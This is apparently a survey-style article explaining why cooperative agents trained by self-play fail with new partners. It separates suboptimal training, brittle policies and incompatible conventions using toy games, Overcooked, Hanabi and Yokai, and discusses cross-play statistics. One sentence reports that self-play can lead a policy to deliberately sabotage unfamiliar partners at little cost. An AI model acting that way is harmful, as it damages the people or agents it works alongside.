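# Why agents trained by self-play fail with new partners: separating suboptimal training, brittle policies and incompatible conventions

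## Self-play, cross-play and three reasons for the gap between them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They may be cooks in a simulated kitchen, players of a cooperative card game, or cars that must pass each other on a narrow street. Teammates usually train together, and teams trained this way often do very well. But when researchers repeat the training from scratch and mix members of the two resulting teams, the mixed team often does badly, even though all its members learned the same game by the same method.

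*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible causes of the gap: training that did not reach a good policy, policies that are good only in familiar situations, and incompatible conventions. Each cause needs a different fix, and a low score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Returns with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Researchers usually model a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every time step the environment is in some state. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action. The state and the agents' actions together determine the odds of each possible next state and the reward, which goes to the whole team. Written out, a Dec-POMDP is the tuple

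$$(n, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, O, R, \gamma),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions, $T$ the transition probabilities, $\mathcal{O}$ the possible observations, $O$ the function that gives each agent its observation, $R$ the reward function and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy gives the probability of each action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The return is the total reward a team collects in an episode, which is one full play of the game. A run is one independent training of a team. Runs usually differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the neural networks' starting weights and the random events during training.

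In a two-player game, run $a$ produces one policy for each role, $\pi_a^1$ and $\pi_a^2$. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the expected return when those two policies play together. Self-play pairs agents from the same run, so the self-play return of run $a$ is $J(\pi_a^1, \pi_a^2)$. Cross-play pairs agents from different runs. Either run can supply the agent for either role, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average the two possibilities:

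$$\mathrm{XP}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_a^1, \pi_b^2) + J(\pi_b^1, \pi_a^2)\right].$$

The averaging matters when the roles differ. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that in the cooking game Overcooked, swapping the players' starting positions changed scores most in kitchens whose two sides have different equipment.

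A cross-play matrix lists the return for every pairing of runs, with self-play on the diagonal. The self-play to cross-play gap, or the gap, is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, they earn 1. Self-play training settles on the first action in some runs and on the second in others, and each of those teams earns 2 with itself. Across many runs split evenly between the two actions, a random pairing is equally likely to earn 2 or −2, so mean cross-play is 0 and the gap is 2. A team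 that always chose the third action would earn only 1 in self-play, but it would also earn 1 with any partner.

### Zero-shot coordination

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) turned this weakness into a research problem called zero-shot coordination. The goal is to find a training method whose independently trained agents cooperate the first time they meet. In this setting, several designers must build agents that will later work together on tasks nobody can name in advance. The designers can agree on a learning rule, but they cannot compare strategies.

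The paper's lever game shows that the best choice with a new partner can differ from the one self-play learns. Two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match about one time in nine, for an expected return of about 0.11. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out without shared labels.

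*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same game to distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must fit into whatever team it joins. An agent trained to join self-play teams would guess among the nine levers that give a reward of 1, because its partners pull those. Zero-shot coordination instead assumes that every partner's designer also wanted an agent that works with unfamiliar partners.

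Cross-play between runs is an easy substitute for such meetings, with independent training in place of independent reasoning. If two runs of one method cannot cooperate, there is little reason to expect either to cooperate with a human or with another laboratory's agent. But runs that cooperate with each other may still fail with those partners, since runs that differ only in their seed are clearly more alike than agents from two laboratories. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls high cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient.

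Wolski and colleagues tested how much that likeness inflates the scores. They wrote 22 versions of one zero-shot method, Other-Play, varying details such as the network architecture and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 whose agents had learned the card game Yokai. Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. That is good evidence for the shortcut, though it covers one game, one method and one underlying learning algorithm. It doesn't show how the agents would do with people, or with agents built on some other idea.

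### Suboptimality, brittleness and true coordination challenges

Gessler and colleagues call the first cause suboptimality. It occurs when training is unstable or stops at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Such a run performs poorly even with the partners it trained with, so the problem is not specific to coordination. It can still create a gap by lowering mean cross-play more than mean self-play. Suppose that nine of ten runs score 100 with themselves and with each other, and the tenth scores 0 with every partner, including itself. Mean self-play is 90. The failed run takes part in a fifth of the cross-play pairings, so mean cross-play is 80. The gap is 10, even though the nine competent runs score as well with each other as with themselves.

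A brittle policy performs well in the states self-play visits and poorly in other states it could have learned to handle. Two runs may learn the same plan for a kitchen but differ by a step in their timing, or in where they put down a plate. These differences are harmless in themselves, but they can put a partner in a state it never met in training, where it may stall. Self-play does little to prevent this, because once a team has settled into a routine, its return hardly depends on what its policy would do elsewhere. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) notes that a strong self-play policy is under-specified at many states, so training can even make it deliberately sabotage outsiders in those states with almost no loss of self-play return.

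In a true coordination challenge, competent policies still fail together because they follow incompatible conventions. A convention is a choice among equally good ways of acting or signalling that works only if partners share it. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. In each training run, the robots learn to swerve to one side, and robots from different runs crash half the time.

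These definitions don't fully separate the three causes, so it helps to ask where a policy fails. If a team fails in the states it reaches by itself, the cause is suboptimal training, and the self-play return shows it. If the team does well there but cannot recover when an episode starts from an unfamiliar state, its policies are brittle. If every run's team copes with every state but mixed teams still fail, the problem is a true coordination challenge. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this last distinction with two similar guessing games, the Button Game, where the rules fix what a signal means, and the Cat-Dog game, where they do not.

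*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between situations in Overcooked. In some, the right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is. If the partner already holds a plate and a pot needs an onion, the agent nearer the onions should fetch one. An agent that doesn't is brittle, since no convention would make this failure reasonable. In other situations, the right action depends on the partner. When a partner insists on delivering its soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move. Failure to move is harder to classify, because the agent may never have encountered a blocked corridor, or it may have learned that partners always give way.

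Some clashes of convention also disappear once agents can handle more states. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in the Dual Destination game, where two agents earn a reward by standing on different goal squares. Agents in one self-play run may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while agents in another learn the reverse. These conventions conflict, but each agent can see its partner and avoid a clash by heading for whichever square the partner leaves free. Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play on many random arrangements of the grid. With new partners, on an arrangement withheld from training, these agents earned a normalised reward of 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responds perfectly.

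Gessler and colleagues argue that when agents see the whole state, each can work out a good joint plan from the current position and play its part, so competent agents fail only if their plans conflict immediately. Hidden information removes much of this protection, because the meaning of a signal then depends on when else the sender would have used it, which the receiver cannot infer from the visible state.

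Suboptimal training calls for better training, and brittle policies call for practice in more varied states. Such practice would not tell an agent whether a partner's light stands for a cat or a dog, so to fix incompatible conventions, designers have to change what agents can rely on. Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose actions and observations carry randomly shuffled labels, so that choices based on arbitrary labels no longer help. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had produced them. If that policy acts at random, the agents cannot read hidden meanings into a partner's behaviour, and they fall back on grounded signals, which are actions that reveal information without any prior agreement on their meaning.

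For the same reason, results on a benchmark where one cause dominates are weak evidence about the others. Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the gap in standard Overcooked comes from poor state coverage, meaning that agents met too few of the reachable states in training. If so, a method can outperform others there without solving any problem of incompatible conventions.

### Three test games

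Carroll and colleagues adapted Overcooked from a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team a reward of 20. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with the square in front of it, and both see the whole kitchen. Experiments commonly use episodes of 400 steps.

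The game has five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room, one closer to the ingredients and the other closer to the serving counter. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) points out that the cooks do equally well there whether both circle clockwise or both circle anticlockwise. Forced Coordination splits the equipment between two closed rooms, so neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a larger loop, each cook can carry ingredients all the way round, but the pair does better by passing them across the central counter. OvercookedV2, a successor game by Gessler and colleagues, restricts each cook's view and can show the required recipe to only one of them.

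Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which everyone sees the other hands but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build each colour in order from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard restores one. The team scores a point for each card it has placed, up to 25, but a third wrong play ends the game with a score of 0.

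Hints are too scarce to identify every card that the team needs, so good players also use conventions to draw conclusions from a partner's choice of hint. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A partner from outside the team would take the hint as a statement about colour.

**Yokai.** *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) introduced this game to the field because Hanabi had become too easy. The best Hanabi method averaged 24.48 points in two-player self-play and 24.47 in cross-play. Yokai starts with 16 face-down cards in four colours, or nine cards in three colours in a smaller version. The players must gather each colour into one connected group. On a turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places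 one on the board. Hint cards can show several colours and need not be truthful. A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If all the colours are grouped at that point, each hint card still face down is worth 5 points. In the two-player, nine-card version, a team that uses every hint correctly and never stops early earns 4 points out of a theoretical maximum of 20, so most of the score depends on judging what a partner has already worked out.

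Even with a memory aid showing every card an agent had already seen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 with partners from other training runs. The methods also ranked differently in Hanabi and Yokai. In Hanabi, entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for acting more randomly during training, gave the best results, and Other-Play trailed both it and Off-Belief Learning. In Yokai, Other-Play came first. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that strong entropy regularisation often destabilised learning in Yokai before cross-play reached its best level, so suboptimal training may explain part of the reversal. The size of the gap also depends on how the policies are produced. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Yokai policies as computer programs, and in the same nine-card version, those from GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play.

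## Two small games that tell brittleness from incompatible conventions

Two guessing games are small enough to solve by hand, unlike Overcooked, Hanabi and Yokai, where a gap may have several causes at once. In both games, Alice sees a pet that her partner Bob cannot see, and Bob must guess what it is. Ordinary self-play produces excellent teams and a large gap in each game. The whole gap comes from brittle policies in the Button Game and from incompatible conventions in the Cat-Dog game.

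### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game as a variation on the older Cat-Dog game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob faces $2N$ light bulbs, and Alice's press lights one of them. Number the buttons from 0 to $N-1$, and let $a$ be the button she presses. Let $p$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The bulb that lights up is

$$b = 2a + p.$$

Bob sees the bulb and names a pet. A correct guess earns the team 10, and a wrong one loses 10.

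Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. The other buttons work the same way, so an even bulb always means a cat and an odd bulb a dog. Bob can guess correctly with any Alice without the two agreeing on anything beforehand.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play with independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the return of each action and treats its partner as part of the environment. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, and her Bob had not learned what to do when other bulbs lit up. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and this Bob got a perfect score in every pairing.

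The random Alice gave Bob no information about which buttons the ten trained Alices preferred, and those Alices did not change. Bob only gained practice with every bulb, so poor state coverage explains the entire gap, even though a cross-play matrix full of failures looks like a coordination problem.

An idealised calculation, which is not in Gessler and colleagues' paper, shows how large such a gap can be. Suppose that each Alice picks a button at random for cats and another, possibly the same one, for dogs, and then never changes. Her Bob knows only the bulbs she lit. When any other bulb lights up he guesses at random, which earns 0 on average. A new Alice lights a bulb he knows with probability $1/N$, so

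$$\text{mean cross-play} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot 10 + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot 0 = \frac{10}{N}.$$

With ten buttons, the mean self-play score is 10 and the mean cross-play score is 1, so the gap is 9. With two buttons the gap would be 5, and with a hundred it would be 9.9. The gap grows with the number of buttons, even though the players still have to agree on only one button.

The same reasoning shows how the gap depends on state coverage. If Bob knows a fraction $c$ of the bulbs, mean cross-play is $10c$ and the gap is $10(1-c)$. The gap is 5 if he has learned half of the bulbs and zero if he has learned them all. Real learners try other buttons early in training, so their Bobs may know more than a tenth of the bulbs, which would make the gap smaller than 9.

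The game is a counterexample to a common reading of the gap, such as Wolski and colleagues' claim that a large gap "reveals over-reliance on arbitrary conventions formed during training". Alice's habit causes trouble only because Bob never learned the other bulbs, even though her favourite button is arbitrary and he does rely on it. With enough practice he can play with an Alice who has any habit, but practice would not let him play with partners who follow every possible convention.

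### The Cat-Dog game

Hu and colleagues introduced the Cat-Dog game in their paper on Off-Belief Learning. Bob now has just one light bulb, and a wall hides the pet from him. Alice can turn the light on, leave it off, remove the wall so that Bob sees the pet, or bail out, which ends the game. If she doesn't bail out, Bob guesses which pet it is or bails out himself.

The payoffs vary between papers. In the version by Forkel and colleagues, the two pets are equally likely, removing the wall loses 3, and the team earns 1 if either player bails out. As before, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

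Self-play can reach a perfect score in two ways. Alice can turn the light on for cats and leave it off for dogs, or do the reverse. Either convention earns 10 if Bob shares it. If he follows the opposite one, he guesses wrong every time and the team gets −10. If each run is equally likely to learn either convention, the expected cross-play score is therefore 0, and the gap from self-play is 10. When Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, about half of the pairings in their matrix earned 10 and the rest −10.

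This gap of 10 is hardly different from the Button Game's 9, so its size says little about its cause. The difference lies in what Bob can learn from practice. A Cat-Dog team that signals the pet shows Bob the light on in about half of its games and off in the other half. He has seen both signals many times, and neither is unfamiliar when a new Alice sends it. But the meaning of a signal depends on who sent it. By Bayes' rule, when the light is on, the probability that the pet is a cat is

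$$P(\text{cat}\mid\text{on}) = \frac{P(\text{on}\mid\text{cat})}{P(\text{on}\mid\text{cat}) + P(\text{on}\mid\text{dog})}.$$

Both terms on the right describe Alice's policy. The probability is 1 under one convention, 0 under the other, and ½ if she uses the light at random. In the Button Game, the corresponding probability is 1 for every even bulb and 0 for every odd one, whatever Alice's policy is. Bob can't see the pet in that game either, but, as Gessler and colleagues note, hidden information makes little difference if an agent can infer it from what it sees.

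The training that fixed the Button Game, where it earned Bob 10 with everyone, fails here. A Bob who practised with a random Alice would see the light on equally often for cats and dogs. Guessing would earn him 0 on average and bailing out would earn 1, so he would learn to bail out whenever he saw only the light. He would then earn 1 with an Alice who signals, whichever convention she uses.

In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues trained agents to play as well as possible with a random partner. The agents bailed out, because Alice gains nothing by removing the wall if she expects Bob to guess at random afterwards.

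Larger versions of the game give similar results. In two OvercookedV2 kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built, the cook who sees the recipe can signal it without a penalty, for instance by leaving an ingredient on a counter, or press a button that displays it but incurs a penalty. Under ordinary self-play, the gaps in the two kitchens were 210 and 175. When the researchers also started training episodes from states that mixed teams had reached, the gaps were 176 and 183. The decrease in the first kitchen is small compared with the variation in the results, and the gap in the second did not fall.

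Training on more states would fix one problem in Cat-Dog. Once a team relies on the light, Alice stops removing the wall, so Bob may never learn to name a pet he can see. If he guessed at random when he saw the pet, a new Alice who removed the wall would earn −3 on average instead of 7.

### How much of the loss agents can recover

Agents with no shared convention can still score well above 0. If Alice always removes the wall and Bob names the pet he sees, they earn 10 − 3 = 7. Agents from any two runs that learn this policy can work together, because removing the wall is a grounded signal.

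They cannot do better than 7 in a single game because the game has a symmetry, meaning a relabelling that leaves it unchanged. Swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout the rules while leaving the light alone gives the same game, so the rules favour neither signalling convention. A policy that treats the two pets alike has to use the light equally often for both, and then the light carries no information. Bob's best reply is to bail out for 1, which Alice can also get by bailing out herself. The only better choice left is to remove the wall.

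The loss of 10 between self-play and cross-play therefore has two parts:

$$10 - 0 = \underbrace{(7-0)}_{\text{recoverable}} + \underbrace{(10-7)}_{\text{price of having no shared convention}}.$$

A training method that leads every run to remove the wall recovers the 7. Agents would gain the remaining 3 if they agreed about the light beforehand. No method can recover it for agents that meet once and have no prior agreement or common labels.

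The same calculation works for the Button Game and for other penalties for removing the wall. Hu and colleagues originally set that penalty at 5, and Forkel and colleagues also tried 8.

| Game | Mean self-play | Mean cross-play | Best return without a shared convention | Recoverable loss | Price of having no convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Game, ten buttons (idealised) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
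| Cat-Dog, wall costs 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Cat-Dog, wall costs 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat-Dog, wall costs 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three versions of Cat-Dog have a gap of 10, yet a better training method could gain 7 points in one and only 2 in another. To judge a method, researchers need to compare its cross-play return with the best return that compatible policies could reach. The gap alone can be misleading, because a team that always bails out also has no gap but earns only 1 point. Forkel and colleagues found this problem with strong entropy regularisation. Their agents removed the wall when doing so deducted 3 points but bailed out when it deducted 8.

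The two fixes also affect self-play differently. A Bob who learns every bulb in the Button Game still earns 10 with his original partner. In Cat-Dog, a team that gives up its convention and removes the wall sees its self-play score drop from 10 to 7. Hu and colleagues saw the equivalent drop with a higher penalty for removing the wall, where agents trained with Off-Belief Learning earned 5 in both self-play and cross-play. It can be reasonable to accept a lower self-play score in exchange for compatibility, so a drop doesn't have to mean that training went wrong.

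These figures assume that the two conventions are equally common. Suppose instead that a fraction $q$ of all runs turn the light on for cats. An Alice who does the same earns $20q - 10$ on average with a random Bob, which beats the safe 7 only if $q$ is above 0.85. Across the whole population, the gap is

$$10 - 10(2q-1)^2 = 40q(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.9$ the gap is only 3.6, and it vanishes if every run learns the same convention. But the convention is still arbitrary, and it will fail with a partner from elsewhere who learned the opposite one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. The language model Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for cats, so it did well with itself but poorly with other models.

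Repeating the game would also change the calculation, since the 3 points are out of reach only because Cat-Dog ends after one guess. If the same two players met several times and saw the result of each guess, they could work out what the light had meant in the first game and use that meaning from then on.

### When both agents see everything

If the wall were made of glass, Bob would name the pet, earn 10 and ignore the light. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) shows how full observability simplifies a longer task. Agents that know the rules can work out which joint actions are optimal in each state. The task then becomes a series of small games, one for each state, in which the agents only have to settle on the same optimal joint action. If they do so in every state, they follow an optimal policy for the whole task.

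The agents can still clash when they choose at the same moment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if a single controller chose every agent's action, it could treat a fully observable team task as an ordinary single-agent planning problem. Separate agents, however, may each play their part in a different optimal joint action, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad. In the simplest case, two players choose between two actions and earn 1 if they match. Hu and colleagues point out that even Off-Belief Learning can settle on either action here, because there are no past actions to reinterpret. The difficulty would disappear if the players moved in turn and the second could see the first one's choice.

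Hayler and colleagues based a game of this kind on a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. In their Narrow Tunnel game, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five squares and have to swap places. The middle square has room for only one of them. On each turn, both choose at once whether to move left, move right or stay, and the team loses 1 point per turn until they have swapped. If both try to enter the middle square, neither moves. Agents trained in one run may learn that the agent on the left goes first, and agents trained in another that the agent on the right does. In a mixed team, both agents then push forward or both wait.

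An immediate clash can repeat, so Gessler and colleagues' argument that fully observable games cause only immediate clashes needs some care. After a failed attempt in the tunnel, the agents are back in the same state. If each makes the same choice again, they can stay stuck until the game ends, however well they understand the game. They need to vary their choices. Treutlein and colleagues describe an algorithm that Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents choose at random among the optimal actions until their choices fit together. If each agent in the tunnel tosses a coin to decide whether to enter, exactly one of them enters half the time. They need two attempts on average, so they lose about one turn by not having a convention.

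Randomising carries little risk in the tunnel because a failed attempt does no damage. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge. If both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and the team loses 1,000 points. As in the tunnel, both agents see everything, but one clash can end the game.

Under full observability, a clash of conventions therefore has to show up as agents that get in each other's way or make choices that don't fit together. If an Overcooked agent holding an onion stands still beside a free pot with nobody blocking it, a brittle policy is the more likely explanation.

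## Measuring the gap and removing runs that did not learn the task

To explain a gap in a larger game such as Overcooked, Hanabi or Yokai, researchers have to start from the scores of the runs they trained. They first need to measure the gap with a realistic margin of error, then check whether some runs never learned the task.

### Building the cross-play matrix

Researchers fill a cross-play matrix by averaging the return of every pairing over many episodes. The cell in row $j$ and column $k$ holds $J(\pi_j^1, \pi_k^2)$, so each pair of runs fills two cells, one for each way of assigning the roles.

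Playing games takes far less time than training agents. Forkel and colleagues could play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, but a single two-player run took them more than 40 hours to train. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, filled a matrix for 128 Hanabi agents with 2,500 games per cell, almost 41 million games in total. With that many games, random deals hardly affect the averages. The main uncertainty is whether another set of training runs would produce similar numbers.

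Two papers scored the same twelve agents but reported different standard errors. Hu and colleagues, who trained the agents for their Other-Play paper, reported a mean cross-play score of 15.32 with a standard error of 0.65. Lucas and Allen reported 15.3 with a standard error of 0.01, which they attributed to the large number of games. The 0.01 reflects how precisely they measured those twelve agents, not how much the score would change with twelve new ones.

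### Why the usual standard error is too small

Even an error based on pairings instead of games is usually too small. Most papers, according to Forkel and colleagues, treat every cell off the diagonal as a separate measurement. With $m$ runs of a two-player game there are $m(m-1)$ such cells, and the naive estimates of their mean and variance are

$$\hat\mu_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} J(\pi_j^1,\pi_k^2), \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\left(J(\pi_j^1,\pi_k^2)-\hat\mu_{\text{naive}}\right)^2.$$

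Dividing $\hat\sigma_{\text{naive}}$ by $\sqrt{m(m-1)}$ gives the correct standard error only if the cells are independent. They are not, because each run appears in $2(m-1)$ cells, and a poor run lowers the scores in all of them. Ten runs fill 90 cells but provide only ten independent trainings. The naive mean is unbiased, so only its standard error is wrong.

Forkel and colleagues' correction is to use each run once. Researchers train $2m$ runs and divide them into $m$ separate pairs $(a_j, b_j)$. They average the two role assignments within each pair, which gives $m$ independent scores, and apply the ordinary formulas:

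$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{XP}(a_j,b_j), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{XP}(a_j,b_j)-\hat\mu\right)^2, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Suppose there are four runs, A to D, of a game in which competent teams score 20. A, B and C have learned the game and work well together, while D scores 0 with everyone. Six of the twelve cells off the diagonal hold 20 and the six that involve D hold 0, so the mean is 10 and the naive standard error is 3.0. Pairing A with B and C with D instead gives two scores, 20 and 0, with the same mean but a standard error of 10. The larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty, since one failed run was enough to halve the average.

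Two pairs are too few to estimate a spread reliably, so a fairer comparison considers many repetitions of the experiment. If each run has a one-in-four chance of failing like D, the mean of all pairings from four runs would vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 6.7, while the naive formula would typically give about 2.2. With twelve runs, the true standard deviation would be 3.8 and the naive estimate about 0.8. Adding runs makes the naive formula understate the spread by a larger factor, because the number of cells grows much faster than the number of runs.

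Using separate pairs makes the mean less precise, because twelve runs give 66 possible pairs and this method uses only six. In the same example, the standard deviation of the mean rises from 3.8 to 4.1. A reasonable compromise is to keep the mean of all pairings and estimate its error by leaving out one run at a time and recording how much the mean changes.

The correction matters most when some runs do badly with every partner. In the Cat-Dog game with two equally common conventions, a failure between runs A and B doesn't help predict how A will do with run C. The naive error is then too small by a factor of about 1.4, only because the formula counts each pair of runs twice.

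Forkel and colleagues used the naive formulas for their main Hanabi results to match earlier papers, and because many more runs were impractical when one run of Off-Belief Learning took more than 240 hours. Narrow error margins in published cross-play tables therefore warrant some caution.

### How many runs to train

Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to be multimodal, meaning they cluster around several separate values. In the Cat-Dog game the only values are 10 and −10, so no pairing scores the average of 0. The pattern is similar but less extreme in Overcooked's Counter Circuit, where Gessler and colleagues trained ten ordinary self-play runs. These runs averaged 163 with their own partners and 59 with each other. The standard deviation of the cross-play scores was 57, almost as large as their mean, because some pairings worked while many failed completely.

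A small set of runs can miss a whole cluster. If two conventions are equally common, four runs have a 1 in 8 chance of all learning the same one, and the matrix would then show no gap. With eight runs, the chance falls to 1 in 128. Detecting rarer problems takes more runs. If one run in ten fails, researchers must train 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few have the computing time for that in a large game. Wolski and colleagues trained only eight runs of each version because each took up to nine hours. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 runs per setting in Overcooked, 16 in Yokai and only four in Hanabi.

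### How a weak run differs from a clash of conventions

The mean of a matrix can hide the pattern that explains it. Here are two invented matrices for four runs each:

$$\text{One weak run: }\begin{pmatrix}20&20&20&2\\20&20&20&2\\20&20&20&2\\2&2&2&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Two conventions: }\begin{pmatrix}20&20&2&2\\20&20&2&2\\2&2&20&20\\2&2&20&20\end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the fourth run fails with every partner, including its own, so its diagonal score, row and column are all low. The gap is 4.5, and removing that run eliminates it. On the right, every diagonal score is high, and the runs form two blocks whose members cooperate with each other but not with the other block. The gap is 12, and removing any single run leaves it unchanged.

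Real matrices are rarely ordered so conveniently. Lucas and Allen trained ten pairs on a version of the Cat-Dog game, and the resulting matrix looks like a checkerboard. Scores are highest where two runs happened to give the signal the same meaning and lowest where they gave it opposite meanings. Researchers can reorder the rows and columns to group compatible runs, which turns the checkerboard into two blocks.

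High scores on the diagonal make suboptimal training an unlikely explanation for low scores elsewhere in the matrix, but they do not show that the runs learned incompatible conventions. In the Button Game, brittle policies alone produce the same pattern. Brittleness could even produce blocks of high scores, because two runs that learned the same routine will keep each other in familiar states.

### How cooperative training gets stuck

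Learning in a team is less stable than learning alone because each agent's partner changes its behaviour too, so an action that worked earlier in training may stop working. Small changes in a training setting can therefore determine whether a team learns anything. In Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that raising the entropy coefficient from 0.05 to 0.08 cut Other-Play's self-play score from 6.6 to 0.1.

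Teams can also settle on a joint strategy that is safe but mediocre. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied when cooperative learners reach the best equilibrium and when they reach a worse one. An equilibrium is a combination of choices that no player can improve by changing alone. A classic example from their work is the climbing game, in which two players choose one of three actions at the same moment and receive the same reward. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a training method for teams of agents, uses these payoffs:

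| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **First player: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First player: C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The highest payoff is 11, when the first player chooses C and the second chooses A. But early in training each player's partner acts almost at random, so each action seems to be worth its average payoff across the partner's possible actions. For the first player, those averages are 3.7 for A, −7.7 for B and −6.3 for C. For the second, they are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. The first player therefore starts to prefer A and the second starts to prefer C, a combination that pays 5.

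From there the team can improve in small steps. The second player can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and the first can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. After that, any change by one player alone lowers the reward. The team would earn 11 if the first player switched to C and the second to A at the same time, but it loses 30 if only one of them switches.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this problem relative overgeneralisation. In one example, the three equilibria are worth 10, 6 and 4, and players who judge their actions against a randomly exploring partner choose the one worth 4.

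Ruhdorfer and colleagues seem to have run into the same trap in Yokai. When they added one or two hidden layers to their usual network, teams averaged exactly 4.0 points in self-play and never ended a game early. A team earns 4.0 points by placing every hint correctly and letting the game run to its end. The larger networks had learned a safe strategy and apparently never progressed to a better one.

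Local optima do not always cause a gap. If every run of the climbing game ends at 7, mixed teams also score 7, and the gap is zero even though all the runs are suboptimal. If some runs end at 7 and others at 11, a team that pairs one of each scores −30. The matrix then has two blocks, just as it would with two conventions, and every run does fairly well with its own partner. But the diagonal scores are 7 in one block and 11 in the other, so the two outcomes are not equally good and are not rival conventions. Better training would bring every run to 11 and close the gap. A difference in self-play scores between blocks is therefore a reason to look for a local optimum before blaming conventions.

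### Screening runs by their self-play scores

The simplest screen removes every run whose self-play return falls below a threshold. Researchers should choose the threshold before they look at the cross-play scores, so that they can't adjust it to make the gap look small. They should also base it on the task, for instance on the score of a known safe strategy, because comparing runs only with each other can miss a weakness they share. For example, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary runs in Overcooked's Coordination Ring averaged 214 with a standard deviation of only 8, but runs trained from more varied starting states averaged 269.

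A threshold can also be too high. In the version of the Cat-Dog game where removing the wall reduces the return by 3, a cut-off of 8 would keep every team that relies on the light and discard the team that removes the wall, whose players earn 7 with any partner. Methods that give up some self-play return for compatibility need a threshold low enough to allow for that loss.

Longer training helps distinguish an unfinished run from one that is stuck. If the self-play return is still rising when training stops, it is too early to judge the run's cross-play. If the run is stuck at a local optimum, its return stays flat however long training continues. It may need a different exploration method or a restart from another seed.

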